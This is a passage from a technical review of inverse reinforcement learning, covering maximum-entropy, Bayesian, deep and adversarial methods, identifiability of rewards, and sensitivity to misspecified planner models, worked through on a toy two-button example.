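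*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected the earlier method. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each of the agent's choices, given what the agent knows at the time, and leaves out the uncertainty in how the environment changes. Maximising it under the same matching requirement gives exactly the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation. In a small change to the calculation, the causal version values the future with the ordinary average, Σ P V(s′), instead of log Σ P exp V(s′), which the best outcome dominates. The two are the same when transitions are deterministic.

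### The economists' version

Rust reached the same equations in 1987, in his work on the bus-depot manager, without assuming that the manager makes mistakes. In his model, the manager's reward for an action is R(s, a) + ε(a). The term ε is a taste shock, something that affects the manager's choice but that the researcher can't see, such as a mechanic's remark about an odd noise. The manager always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a).

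Rawat and Rust show how this connects to maximum entropy. They start with shocks that are independent across actions and over time, each following a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a given action has the highest value is then exactly the softmax formula, with the spread of the shocks as the temperature. The average value of the best action is the soft maximum, so planning ahead gives the soft Bellman equation. Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed point algorithm, has the same structure as the loop above, with an inner step that solves this equation and an outer step that improves the fit.

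The model uses a Gumbel distribution for the shocks because it keeps the formulas simple. With normally distributed shocks, for example, a computer has to approximate the results. The model also makes a strong assumption in treating the shocks as independent over time, since whatever makes someone avoid the hill on Monday may still be there on Tuesday.

The readings differ over what happened in the 12 trials when the agent pressed left. In Rust's reading, left was the best choice each time, for reasons the observer could not see. The average shock, or unseen reward, behind an action taken with probability π is −τ log π, so a left press brought the agent an average of 2.12 in unseen reward and a right press 0.13. The average over all presses is 0.37, which equals the entropy of the agent's policy. In the machine-learning version, the agent receives this amount as a bonus for varying its choices.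 Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of her own policy, although they note that Matějka and McKay derived the softmax rule for one-off choices from the cost of gathering information. Gleave and Toyer treat the bonus as a way to model random mistakes. In the original derivation, the researchers maximised entropy to avoid reading more into the recordings than the feature counts required, and it was not part of either party's preferences.

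Anyone who acts on the result needs to know which reading is right. If the left presses were mistakes, clearer labels should make them rarer, and a helper who overrode them would help the agent. If they reflected passing needs, clearer labels would make no difference, and the helper would harm the agent 12 times in a hundred.

### A distribution over rewards

Suppose the agent presses right ten times out of ten. The likelihood keeps rising as the gap between R(B) and R(A) grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The observer needs a way to express that a gap of a million is implausible.

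In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating the reward itself as uncertain. The observer starts with a prior, p(R), which says how plausible each reward function was before any behaviour came in. The likelihood, p(D | R), is the probability of the demonstrations D under the softmax rule if R is the true reward. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

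p(R | D) ∝ p(D | R) p(R)

The result is a probability distribution over reward functions. Where the behaviour leaves the reward open, the posterior stays wide.

This example uses the two-button world with γ still at 0.9, the temperature still at 1, and a bell-shaped prior for the gap, centred on zero. After 88 right presses in 100, the most probable gap is 2.00 if the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and 2.21 if it has a standard deviation of 10, so the choice of prior makes little difference. After ten right presses in ten, the same two priors give about 1.7 and 5.6. The estimate therefore depends more on the prior when the agent is perfectly consistent than when it is noisy.

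The likelihood in this method applies the softmax rule to the values of an optimal agent. This makes no difference in the two-button world, but on branching routes it produces the uneven split of 50%, 25% and 25%. Rawat and Rust therefore describe the noise in Bayesian IRL as error in optimising.

The Bayesian view also makes the assumptions of older methods easier to see. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's margin method amounts to picking the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards of zero in most states. Choi and Kim (2011) showed in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier IRL algorithms fit the same framework, so an observer who uses one of them adopts a prior, perhaps without meaning to.

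The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir explored it by sampling. Their algorithm moves through the space of reward functions and spends more time in the more probable regions. It has to solve the forward problem repeatedly, which restricted the method to small environments.

### Rewards from neural networks

Maximum-entropy IRL is hard to scale because its training loop needs known transition probabilities and a list of all the states, and somebody has to choose the features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that computes the reward of each state. Training still compares observed with expected state visits, and passes the difference back through the network to adjust its parameters. Gleave and Toyer point out that the feature-matching argument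 no longer applies to such a reward, but training can still maximise the likelihood of the observed behaviour.

Guided cost learning, a 2016 method, runs a few steps of reinforcement learning in each round instead of fully solving the forward problem. It samples paths from a policy that improves alongside the reward, and gives more weight to paths that the policy produces too rarely.

Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, trains two networks against each other. A policy produces behaviour, and a discriminator estimates whether a given action came from the demonstrator or from the policy. The discriminator has a special form,

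D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

and the policy learns to fool it. When the discriminator can no longer tell them apart, D is one half everywhere, so f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's own choice probabilities, the trivial reward that only restates the policy. In the two-button world, f is −0.13 for right and −2.12 for left.

They split f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to be the reward and h accounts for the value of being in a good position. In the two-button world, this split recovers a gap of 2.21 between g(B) and g(A). They proved that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. They also tested the method on a simulated four-legged "ant", disabling two of its legs after training. A policy learned by plain adversarial imitation failed completely, whereas an ant retrained on the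 inferred reward learned a new way to crawl. When rewards depend on actions, as the cost of a purchase does, the split is no longer unique. Lee, Sudhir and Wang dealt with this in a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction by fixing the reward for quitting at zero.

Such methods make the estimated reward much harder to interpret. The taxi model has a short list of weights, so anyone can look up the weight on a turn. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, which infers the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips, has 360 million parameters. One remedy is to train a simple model to imitate the complicated one. Liang and colleagues (2025) fitted an ordinary softmax model with a few preference weights to the choice probabilities of a deep adversarial model of travel. But those weights describe the network's choices, so they can be no more accurate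 about the travellers than the network is.

Zhu and colleagues also warn that most IRL methods optimise an objective with many local optima and may stop at one that isn't the best, so a second run may return a different reward. This is a serious problem for a neuroscientist who designs the next experiment around the inferred reward.

### From values back to rewards

Several recent estimators save work by turning the calculation round. Getting from a reward to Q means solving the forward problem, but getting back takes one subtraction:

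R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

A method can therefore fit Q to the observed choices first and compute the reward afterwards. Kang and colleagues' GLADIUS (2025) does this with two neural networks, one for Q and one for the expected value of the next state. It learns from recorded transitions, so it doesn't need to be given the transition probabilities. The reward for one action in each state must already be known, because choices show only the differences in Q between actions. If the networks can represent the true functions, the method provably converges to the correct reward as data and training time grow.

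Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) also work from recorded transitions, but they keep the reward as a weighted sum of known features, which makes it easier to interpret. Oğuz and Bray (2026) report making the economists' estimation up to a thousand times faster. According to Rawat and Rust, methods that learn from recorded transitions assume that the agent has correct beliefs about what follows its actions. A bee that is wrong about where the nectar is would violate this assumption, however much data there was.

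The same reversal has made Bayesian IRL faster. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, which samples Q-values and derives the rewards from them. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) replaced sampling with a neural network that outputs an average and a spread for each Q-value. They tested it on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with only five five-step demonstrations per grid. A 90% interval should contain the true reward nine times out of ten. Their intervals did so in 90.1% of states, and ValueWalk's in 88.8%. The figure for AVRIL, an earlier fast method, was 52.1%, so its intervals were far too narrow.

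These intervals were accurate for simulated agents that followed the softmax rule the method assumes. For a real animal, they would leave out the uncertainty about which rule the animal follows. Bajgar and colleagues also trained their method on raw images from two Atari games, a first for Bayesian IRL. After 20 demonstrations of each game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a leading imitation method. They measured its score and how well it predicted the expert's moves, so the results show that it can learn to play from pixels, but not that it recovered the reward the expert had trained on.

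## When do different rewards explain the same behaviour?

The agent in the two-button world presses right 88% of the time. One observer assumes that its rewards depend only on the states and concludes that B is worth 2.21 more than A. Another assumes that the agent likes the right button itself and concludes that pressing it is worth 1.99. Both rewards predict the same 88%. The observers would still disagree if they watched forever, even if they knew the agent's discount factor and temperature and knew that it follows the softmax rule. This is the problem of identifiability, which is whether unlimited data could single out one reward function or only a set of them.

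### Changes that behaviour cannot reveal

The simplest such change is to add a constant. If every step brings one extra unit of reward whatever the agent does, no action gains an advantage over another. At a discount factor of 0.9, the value of every state rises by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. This holds only if the task never ends. The cyclist's ride ends, so an extra unit per step would favour the river route, which takes one step longer.

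Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change an optimal agent's behaviour either. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no environment could reveal either change through such an agent's behaviour, and they compare rescaling to counting in cents instead of dollars. Doubling a softmax agent's rewards, however, makes it choose worse actions less often, so an observer who knows its temperature can work out the scale.

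The third change, potential shaping, is less obvious. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a. The shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This works like a loan, which the agent receives on the way into a state and repays, with interest, on the way out. Along a path through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

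(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent is already in s₀ when it chooses, so every path loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best. For a softmax agent, Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s) for every action, so the differences between actions, and therefore the choice probabilities, stay the same. If the task can end, the final state must have a potential of zero. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

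Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how many rewards fit a softmax agent's policy. Choose any value V(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces both the observed policy and those values:

R(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Setting V to zero everywhere gives the trivial reward that only restates the policy. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk numbers and the policy fixes n(k − 1) of them, so n remain free. In the two-button world, two of the four numbers are free: a harmless constant, and a number that determines how much of the agent's behaviour comes from liking B and how much from liking the button.

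### Swapping the wires

Suppose someone swaps the wires, so that left now leads to B and right to A, and the agent knows this. If B is worth 2.21 more than A, the agent will press left 88% of the time. If instead pressing right is itself worth 1.99, the agent will still press right 88% of the time.

The agent could also have a mixture of the two motives. If B is worth g more than A and pressing right is worth b, we can infer only that 0.9g + b = 1.99 from the behaviour before the swap. After the swap, the log-odds of pressing right are b − 0.9g. An agent that strongly prefers B to A (g = 10) but dislikes pressing right (b = −7.01) would also have pressed right 88% of the time before the swap, but would almost never do so afterwards.

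This is consistent with the theorem that shaping is harmless under any transition probabilities. Giving B a potential of 2.21 and A a potential of zero moves the reward for being in B one step earlier, so the agent receives 0.9 × 2.21 = 1.99 for arriving there. That shaped reward still predicts 88% left presses after the swap. The prediction goes wrong when the observer attaches the reward to pressing right instead of to arriving in B. Under the old wiring the two always happened together, so the observer could not tell from the record which one was rewarded.

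Some predictions are safe even when more than one reward explains the behaviour. If somebody leaves the wires unchanged and pays the agent one unit for each left press, both rewards predict 73% right presses. When two rewards differ by shaping, adding the same payment to both doesn't change the difference between them, so they still predict the same behaviour. The same is true of a tax change that affects only what people pay and not what happens to them next. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that some predictions about new policies hold even when behaviour only partly determines the reward.

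### What different data leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which rewards can't be told apart using each of many kinds of data, assuming one fixed environment and unlimited data. One kind was comparisons, in which a person sees two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one.

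| What the observer has | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| An optimal agent's choices in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Recordings of an optimal agent | The same, plus almost anything in states it never visits |
| A softmax agent's choice probabilities | Potential shaping, and how a reward is split among an action's possible outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole runs, with softmax errors | Shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
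| Comparisons of fragments of any length, with softmax errors | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length, without errors | The rewards for impossible steps, the scale and, in some environments, everything but the order of the rewards and which are zero |

A person who sometimes makes mistakes is more informative than one who never does, because how often she picks the worse fragment shows how close the two are in value, just as the agent's mistakes showed how much it preferred B. This requires that her errors follow the softmax rule exactly and that she judge each pair many times. Gleave and Toyer note that asking for comparisons can avoid the ambiguity of demonstrations but takes more mental effort from the person.

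When an action has uncertain results, it matters how the reward is split among them. The shortcut that might end in disaster was worth −49.5 on average. An agent that received −49.5 whether or not the disaster happened would avoid the shortcut just as reliably. If engineers removed the danger, the agent whose reward depended on the outcome would be willing to use the shortcut, but the agent with the fixed reward would not.

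Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Skalse and colleagues ask whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer. For the same reason, some measures of the distance between two rewards ignore shaping. If the observer wants an optimal policy for the same environment, nearly every kind of data in the table is enough. The exception is comparisons without errors, which rank outcomes but don't show which gambles are worth taking.

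Predictions for a new environment are much less reliable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, a softmax agent's behaviour puts no limit on the average reward of any action whose transition probabilities have changed. Before the swap in the two-button world, the agent had never pressed right and landed in A, so an observer cannot infer the reward for doing so from its behaviour. Without further assumptions, the share of right presses after the swap could be anything. The two observers made definite predictions only because one assumed that the reward depends on the state alone and the other that it depends on the button alone.

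### Fixing part of the reward in advance

Econometricians often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. With n states, this assumption supplies n numbers, exactly as many as the behaviour leaves undetermined.

Quitting is a natural choice for that action, as in Lee, Sudhir and Wang's study of serial fiction. If quitting is worth zero and the temperature is 1, the softmax rule implies that the value of reaching a chapter is minus the logarithm of the probability of quitting there. Suppose 5% of readers quit at one chapter and 2% at the next, with γ at 0.9. The two values are then 3.00 and 3.91. Reading the first chapter is worth 3.00 + log 0.95 = 2.94, which is the reward for reading it plus the discounted value of reaching the next chapter, 0.9 × 3.91 = 3.52. The reward must therefore be 2.94 − 3.52 = −0.58, so readers put up with the first chapter to get to what follows.

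This result depends entirely on the assumption that quitting has a reward of zero. If the second chapter leaves readers on a cliffhanger and quitting there has a reward of −1, the chapter's value is 2.91 instead of 3.91. The same quitting rates then imply that readers enjoy the first chapter, with a reward of +0.32 for reading it. Rawat and Rust call the assumption of a known reward "far from innocuous", because a wrong assumption still fits the behaviour perfectly and can give wrong predictions. In the two-button world, an observer who assumes that pressing left is worth zero in both states will always conclude that pressing right is worth 1.99, even if the agent cares only about B.

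According to Rawat and Rust, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) replace the known action with a known policy that earns zero on average in every state. An observer who assumed that pressing buttons at random earns zero on average in every state would infer rewards of about 1.00 for right and −1.00 for left, and again none for B.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also be enough to identify it, even with one agent in one environment. Two states count as linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state by choosing different actions. Cao and colleagues show that if transitions are deterministic and chains of links connect all the states, the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. In the two-button world, the agent can go from A to either state, so the condition holds and the gap of 2.21 is the only one that fits the behaviour.

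A chessboard fails the test because an agent that must move one square up, down, left or right always alternates between black and white. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from every white one doesn't change the agent's choices, because the 1 subtracted on each white square is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the 0.9 added on the black square before it. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent likes black squares. Letting the agent stay where it is would solve the problem. Fu, Luo and Levine relied on a condition of this sort when they proved that adversarial IRL recovers the true reward, but Cao and colleagues found that the three had not stated precisely what the condition requires of the available actions.

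### Watching the agent in two settings

Without assuming anything about the reward, an observer can watch how behaviour changes between settings. Cao and colleagues proved that two settings are enough to determine a softmax agent's reward up to a constant, if the reward is the same in both and the discount factors or transition probabilities differ in a suitable way.

Suppose the agent presses right only 30% of the time after the swap. The log-odds are then b − 0.9g = −0.85. Before the swap, they were b + 0.9g = 1.99. Solving the two equations gives g = 1.58 and b = 0.57, so the agent wants to be in B and also likes the right button, but less strongly.

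In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) provide a test that an observer can run before collecting any behaviour. For each action a, the observer writes the tables I − γ₁P_a for the first setting and I − γ₂P_a for the second side by side, then stacks the results for all the actions. The two settings determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of the stacked table is 2n − 1. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. For the swapped wires it is 3, as required. Rolland and colleagues also tried 100 sets of random transition probabilities with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time.

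The second setting can pass the test without being useful in practice. If the wires stay as they were but each button leads to the wrong state 1% of the time, the rank is still 3. But an agent that cares only about B would press right 87.6% of the time and one that likes the button would do so 88% of the time, so telling them apart would take more than 20,000 presses. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test that allows for such errors.

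Two agents with the same tastes but different patience can serve as the two settings. In the two-button world, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 that values B at 2.21 more than A would press right 75% of the time, while one that likes the button itself would still press it 88% of the time. But the observer needs to know both discount factors. If the first agent's is 0.9 and the observer thinks the second's is 0.7 when it is 0.5, he will conclude from the 88% and 75% that B is worth 4.43 more than A and that pressing right has a reward of −1.99.

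*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a search over a grid of possible discount factors. In a toy problem with only two experts, every pair on the grid fitted the behaviour perfectly, each with its own reward. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. But in the paper's full set of problems, only the true discount factors could reproduce the experts' policies.

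A deadline can provide several settings at once, because the future matters less as the deadline approaches. Suppose a run in the two-button world ends with the last press, before the agent gets any reward from the state it reaches. On that press, an agent that cares only about B chooses at random, while one that likes the button still chooses right 88% of the time. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which environments allow an observer to determine the reward. For deterministic environments with a deadline, the main requirement is that the agent can reach every state from its starting point in the same number of steps. The chessboard fails again, because after an even number of moves the agent can only be on squares of its starting colour. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions.

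Observing an agent in more settings cannot show how much reward it gets from something it can't affect. A bee that gained extra reward on every sunny day would make the same choices as one that didn't, as long as it could do nothing about the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove this in general, but their experiments suggest that this ambiguity often matters little. In a 400-state grid world with wind, they could not determine the reward however many experts they used. But with four experts, each acting under a different pattern of wind, any reward that fitted them all also gave the right behaviour in other winds.

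Rolland and colleagues found the same in a standard model of a firm choosing how much to invest as its productivity varies randomly. Two settings gave a rank of 552, below the 799 the test required, but the rewards that fitted the firm's behaviour still predicted what it would do if productivity became much more volatile. When they then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, the capital left after wear and tear, and new investment, the firm's behaviour determined the three weights exactly, as 1, 1 and −1.

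### Settings that the observer designs

Amin and Singh ask how much an observer could learn by choosing the environments. They assume an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state, and start with an experimenter who can connect any state to any other. The procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in each one or move to its partner. The preferred states go through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until one is left. That is the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst.
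2. Count the best state as 1 and the worst as 0. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying for good and a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α, halving the range each time, until the agent is indifferent. The reward of that state is then 1 − α.

Because each environment tests all the states at once, 100 states need only about 21 environments to measure every reward to within 0.01.

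Real experimenters are more limited, but they can change an environment by adding walls. Suppose a mouse in an open box always takes the shortest path to a spot x. It may value only x, or it may also value another spot, y, that it passes on the way. The experimenter can add walls so that x is eleven steps away and y only four. If the mouse now goes to y and stays there, and its discount factor is 0.8 per step, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, as much as x.

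Amin and Singh's algorithm chooses each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, even if the agent responds in the least informative way. They prove that this takes only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible plan. They also simulated an agent on a 10 × 10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They first tried to infer the rewards from one maze at a time with a version of Ng and Russell's linear programme, testing 100 mazes and ten penalty weights. Even with the best combination, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. They report that choosing a series of mazes was effective at recovering the rewards.

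### What a biologist, an economist and an auditor can arrange

A biologist in the field has few of these options. She can't choose how patient a bird is, and she can hardly assume that its reward depends only on its location, because flying takes effort. But the bird's surroundings change, and Rolland and colleagues point out that one agent in a changing environment can replace several agents in different ones, provided that its reward stays the same and it adapts to each change. A fallen tree or a feeder that she moves could therefore serve as the second setting. A change of season is riskier, because a hungry bird in winter may not want the same things as a well-fed one in summer. In a laboratory, she could also build mazes.

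Economists can rarely change the environment in which people make choices, but they can often find an action whose reward is plausibly known, such as leaving a market or cancelling a subscription. Company accounts provide features like those in the investment model. A reform that changes the consequences of a choice can serve as a second setting. Two groups of people who differ in patience can also provide one, but only if they want the same things, which is hard to check.

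Someone auditing an AI system has the most freedom to experiment. She can run identical copies of it in as many environments as she can build, and she can often read the probability of each action directly instead of estimating it from observed choices. She usually can't vary the discount factor, because it was a setting of the training process, not of the finished system.

The auditor loses her advantage if the system doesn't adapt to the new environments, because all these results assume that the agent chooses well, given its reward, in every setting. Suppose engineers trained a neural network by rewarding it for reaching B, always with the original wiring. After the swap it might still press right 88% of the time, perhaps because it had only learned to press the button, or because it had learned to pursue something other than B (goal misgeneralisation). The two equations would then give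 0 for g and 1.99 for b, and the auditor would conclude that B had never mattered to the network.

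## What happens when the agent does not plan as the model assumes?

Every method so far assumes a rule for how the agent turns rewards into actions, such as always taking the best action or following the softmax rule. But people misjudge risks and give in to temptation, and a trained network may keep pressing a button after it has been rewired. An observer who doesn't know the rule has to infer both the rule and the reward from the same behaviour.

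### The agent that hates B

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner as a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's skill, false beliefs and biases. They begin their argument by observing that behaviour depends on both the planner and the reward.

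The agent in the two-button world presses right, towards B, 88% of the time. One explanation is that B is worth 2.21 more than A and the agent follows the softmax rule. Another is that B is worth 2.21 less than A and the agent applies the softmax rule with the sign of every reward reversed, so it favours the option worth less. Swapping the wires helped to separate liking B from liking the right button, but it can't separate these two explanations, because under either one the agent would switch to pressing left 88% of the time. In any environment, reversing the sign of the reward leaves behaviour unchanged if the planner reverses it back.

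If we assume nothing about how the agent plans, every reward function fits its behaviour, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and carries out the observed policy. Even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every possible situation would know nothing about its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever someone trying to help the agent does, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

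When many theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But several absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that executes the policy. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes with a planner that maximizes only the next reward. A third combines a reward of −1 for the prescribed action with a planner that minimizes the next reward. The sign-flipped version of the correct pair needs only a few more lines of code, so simplicity can hardly distinguish an agent that likes B from one that hates it.

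The argument also requires a sensible account of a person to be more complex than these absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture, and it is easier to dispute than the rest. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes this behaviour, but a sensible account also has to say how much of each price reflects what the person wants and how much is a mistake. People disagree about such judgements, both within and between cultures. The results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. But the problem of the flipped sign remains even if the conjecture is false.

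### What the replies concede

People infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. If a man eats lunch every day, nobody concludes that he hates food and keeps failing to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about reasonable behaviour, which they did not learn from observation alone. An observer can assume, for example, that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the agent that hates B. But the observer has to supply that assumption, and no behaviour could refute it, so behaviour alone still does not reveal an agent's goals.

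Another reply is to use evidence other than choices. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob's confidence suggests that his is even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win, judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose, judging by his manner. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which reward she has, because one version would call when her estimated chance of winning is above a half and the other when it is below. Relying on the code means accepting that her choice is not enough evidence. The observer would also have to know that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, and brains don't come with such labels.

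Observers can also use what psychologists know about common biases to list a few likely planners, then infer which one applies, together with the reward. This works only if the right planner, or one close to it, is on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer whose list includes only one bias, an excessive preference for immediate rewards, might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night.

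Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of choosing it from a list. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either the observer knows the true reward in some of those tasks or the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the version with known rewards, a neural network learns to predict the demonstrator's policy from each task's map and rewards. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the unknown rewards on other maps until its predictions match the behaviour there.

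Some of their simulated demonstrators were overconfident, underconfident or short-sighted. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy far outweighed the benefit, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. They recommended combining learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

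### Which errors in the rule are harmless?

An observer would not need a perfect model of how the agent plans if small errors in that model led to only small errors in the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless given unlimited data, by two standards. The lenient standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the strict one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

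| What the observer assumes | When the optimal policies are right | When the whole ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | Only if this is true and the observer sees every optimal action | Not guaranteed, even if this is true |
| Softmax over optimal values | If every action has some chance and the best are the most likely | If at most the temperature is wrong |
| Softmax over soft values (maximum causal entropy) | No simple condition known | If at most the temperature is wrong |

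Suppose an agent presses the better button 88% of the time, however much better it is. An observer who assumes the softmax rule will infer a gap of 2.21 between B and A, whether the true gap is 0.01 or 100. The observer can tell which button is best but not how much effort B is worth, so he meets the lenient standard but may fail the strict one in a larger world.

A wrong temperature is less serious because it only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. The paper then considers demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the aim of the task. With enough data, the reward inferred from their behaviour does about as well in new environments as they would.

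### A discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.9

None of the three assumptions in the table tolerates any error, however small, in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result for transition probabilities to every policy that can be computed from the optimal Q-values.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how large the resulting errors can be. They used a distance between rewards that ignores potential shaping, the scale of the reward and how it is split among an action's possible outcomes. The distance ranges from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true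 one.

In the two-button world, for example, the agent's discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91. One reward function that fits the behaviour under that assumption makes B worth 2.19 more than A, gives the agent a penalty of 910 for pressing the button that leads to B, and gives it a bonus of 1,000 once it is there. At 0.91, the penalty and the bonus cancel exactly, because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. At 0.9, the bonus is worth only 900, which leaves a net penalty of 10 for going to B. An agent with this reward function and a discount factor of 0.9 would almost always press left.

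Errors in the transition probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose a model assumes that an action has two equally likely outcomes, with rewards of 1,000 and −1,000, so the action is worth 0 on average. If the true chances are 51% and 49%, it is worth 20.

These are worst cases, because Skalse and Abate count a rule as unreliable if it fails for even one possible reward. An observer who assumes that rewards depend only on the state would never consider the charge of 910. He would infer a gap of 2.19 instead of 2.21, an error of 1%. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the set still includes the true reward.

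They also proved that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. If B is worth 0.001 more than A, the agent presses right 50.02% of the time, and if it is worth 0.001 less, 49.98%. The two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, although the difference hardly matters to the agent in this case. Large shaping terms can hide more important differences in the same way.

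### Tests with biased demonstrators

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion, although they proved a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of recordings, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed rule in every state, yet leads the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. But this demonstrator has to be biased towards exactly the actions in the recordings, which is unlikely by chance.

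Their positive result requires, roughly, that raising a reward never makes an action less likely at first and then more likely again. For reward parameters θ, the average squared error is then at most

(2/c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. A better model of the demonstrator therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error. Hong and colleagues also bounded D for a demonstrator with the wrong discount factor. For two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, their bound is 4.4. In the two-button world the actual divergence would be about 0.00002, so the bound is very loose.

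They tested this on three grids where the only unknown was the reward for reaching a goal. The demonstrator had to avoid lava squares and could stop at a nearer square worth 1 instead of going to the goal. Its moves went astray 30% of the time, a risk that some simulated demonstrators underestimated. Others were short-sighted. In a second task, the game Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the landing pad, and the demonstrators either misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning to play. In both tasks, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the divergence.

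Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then gave the observer a series of models ranging from near-optimal play to this policy. The observer inferred the pad position more accurately as the model got closer to the human policy.

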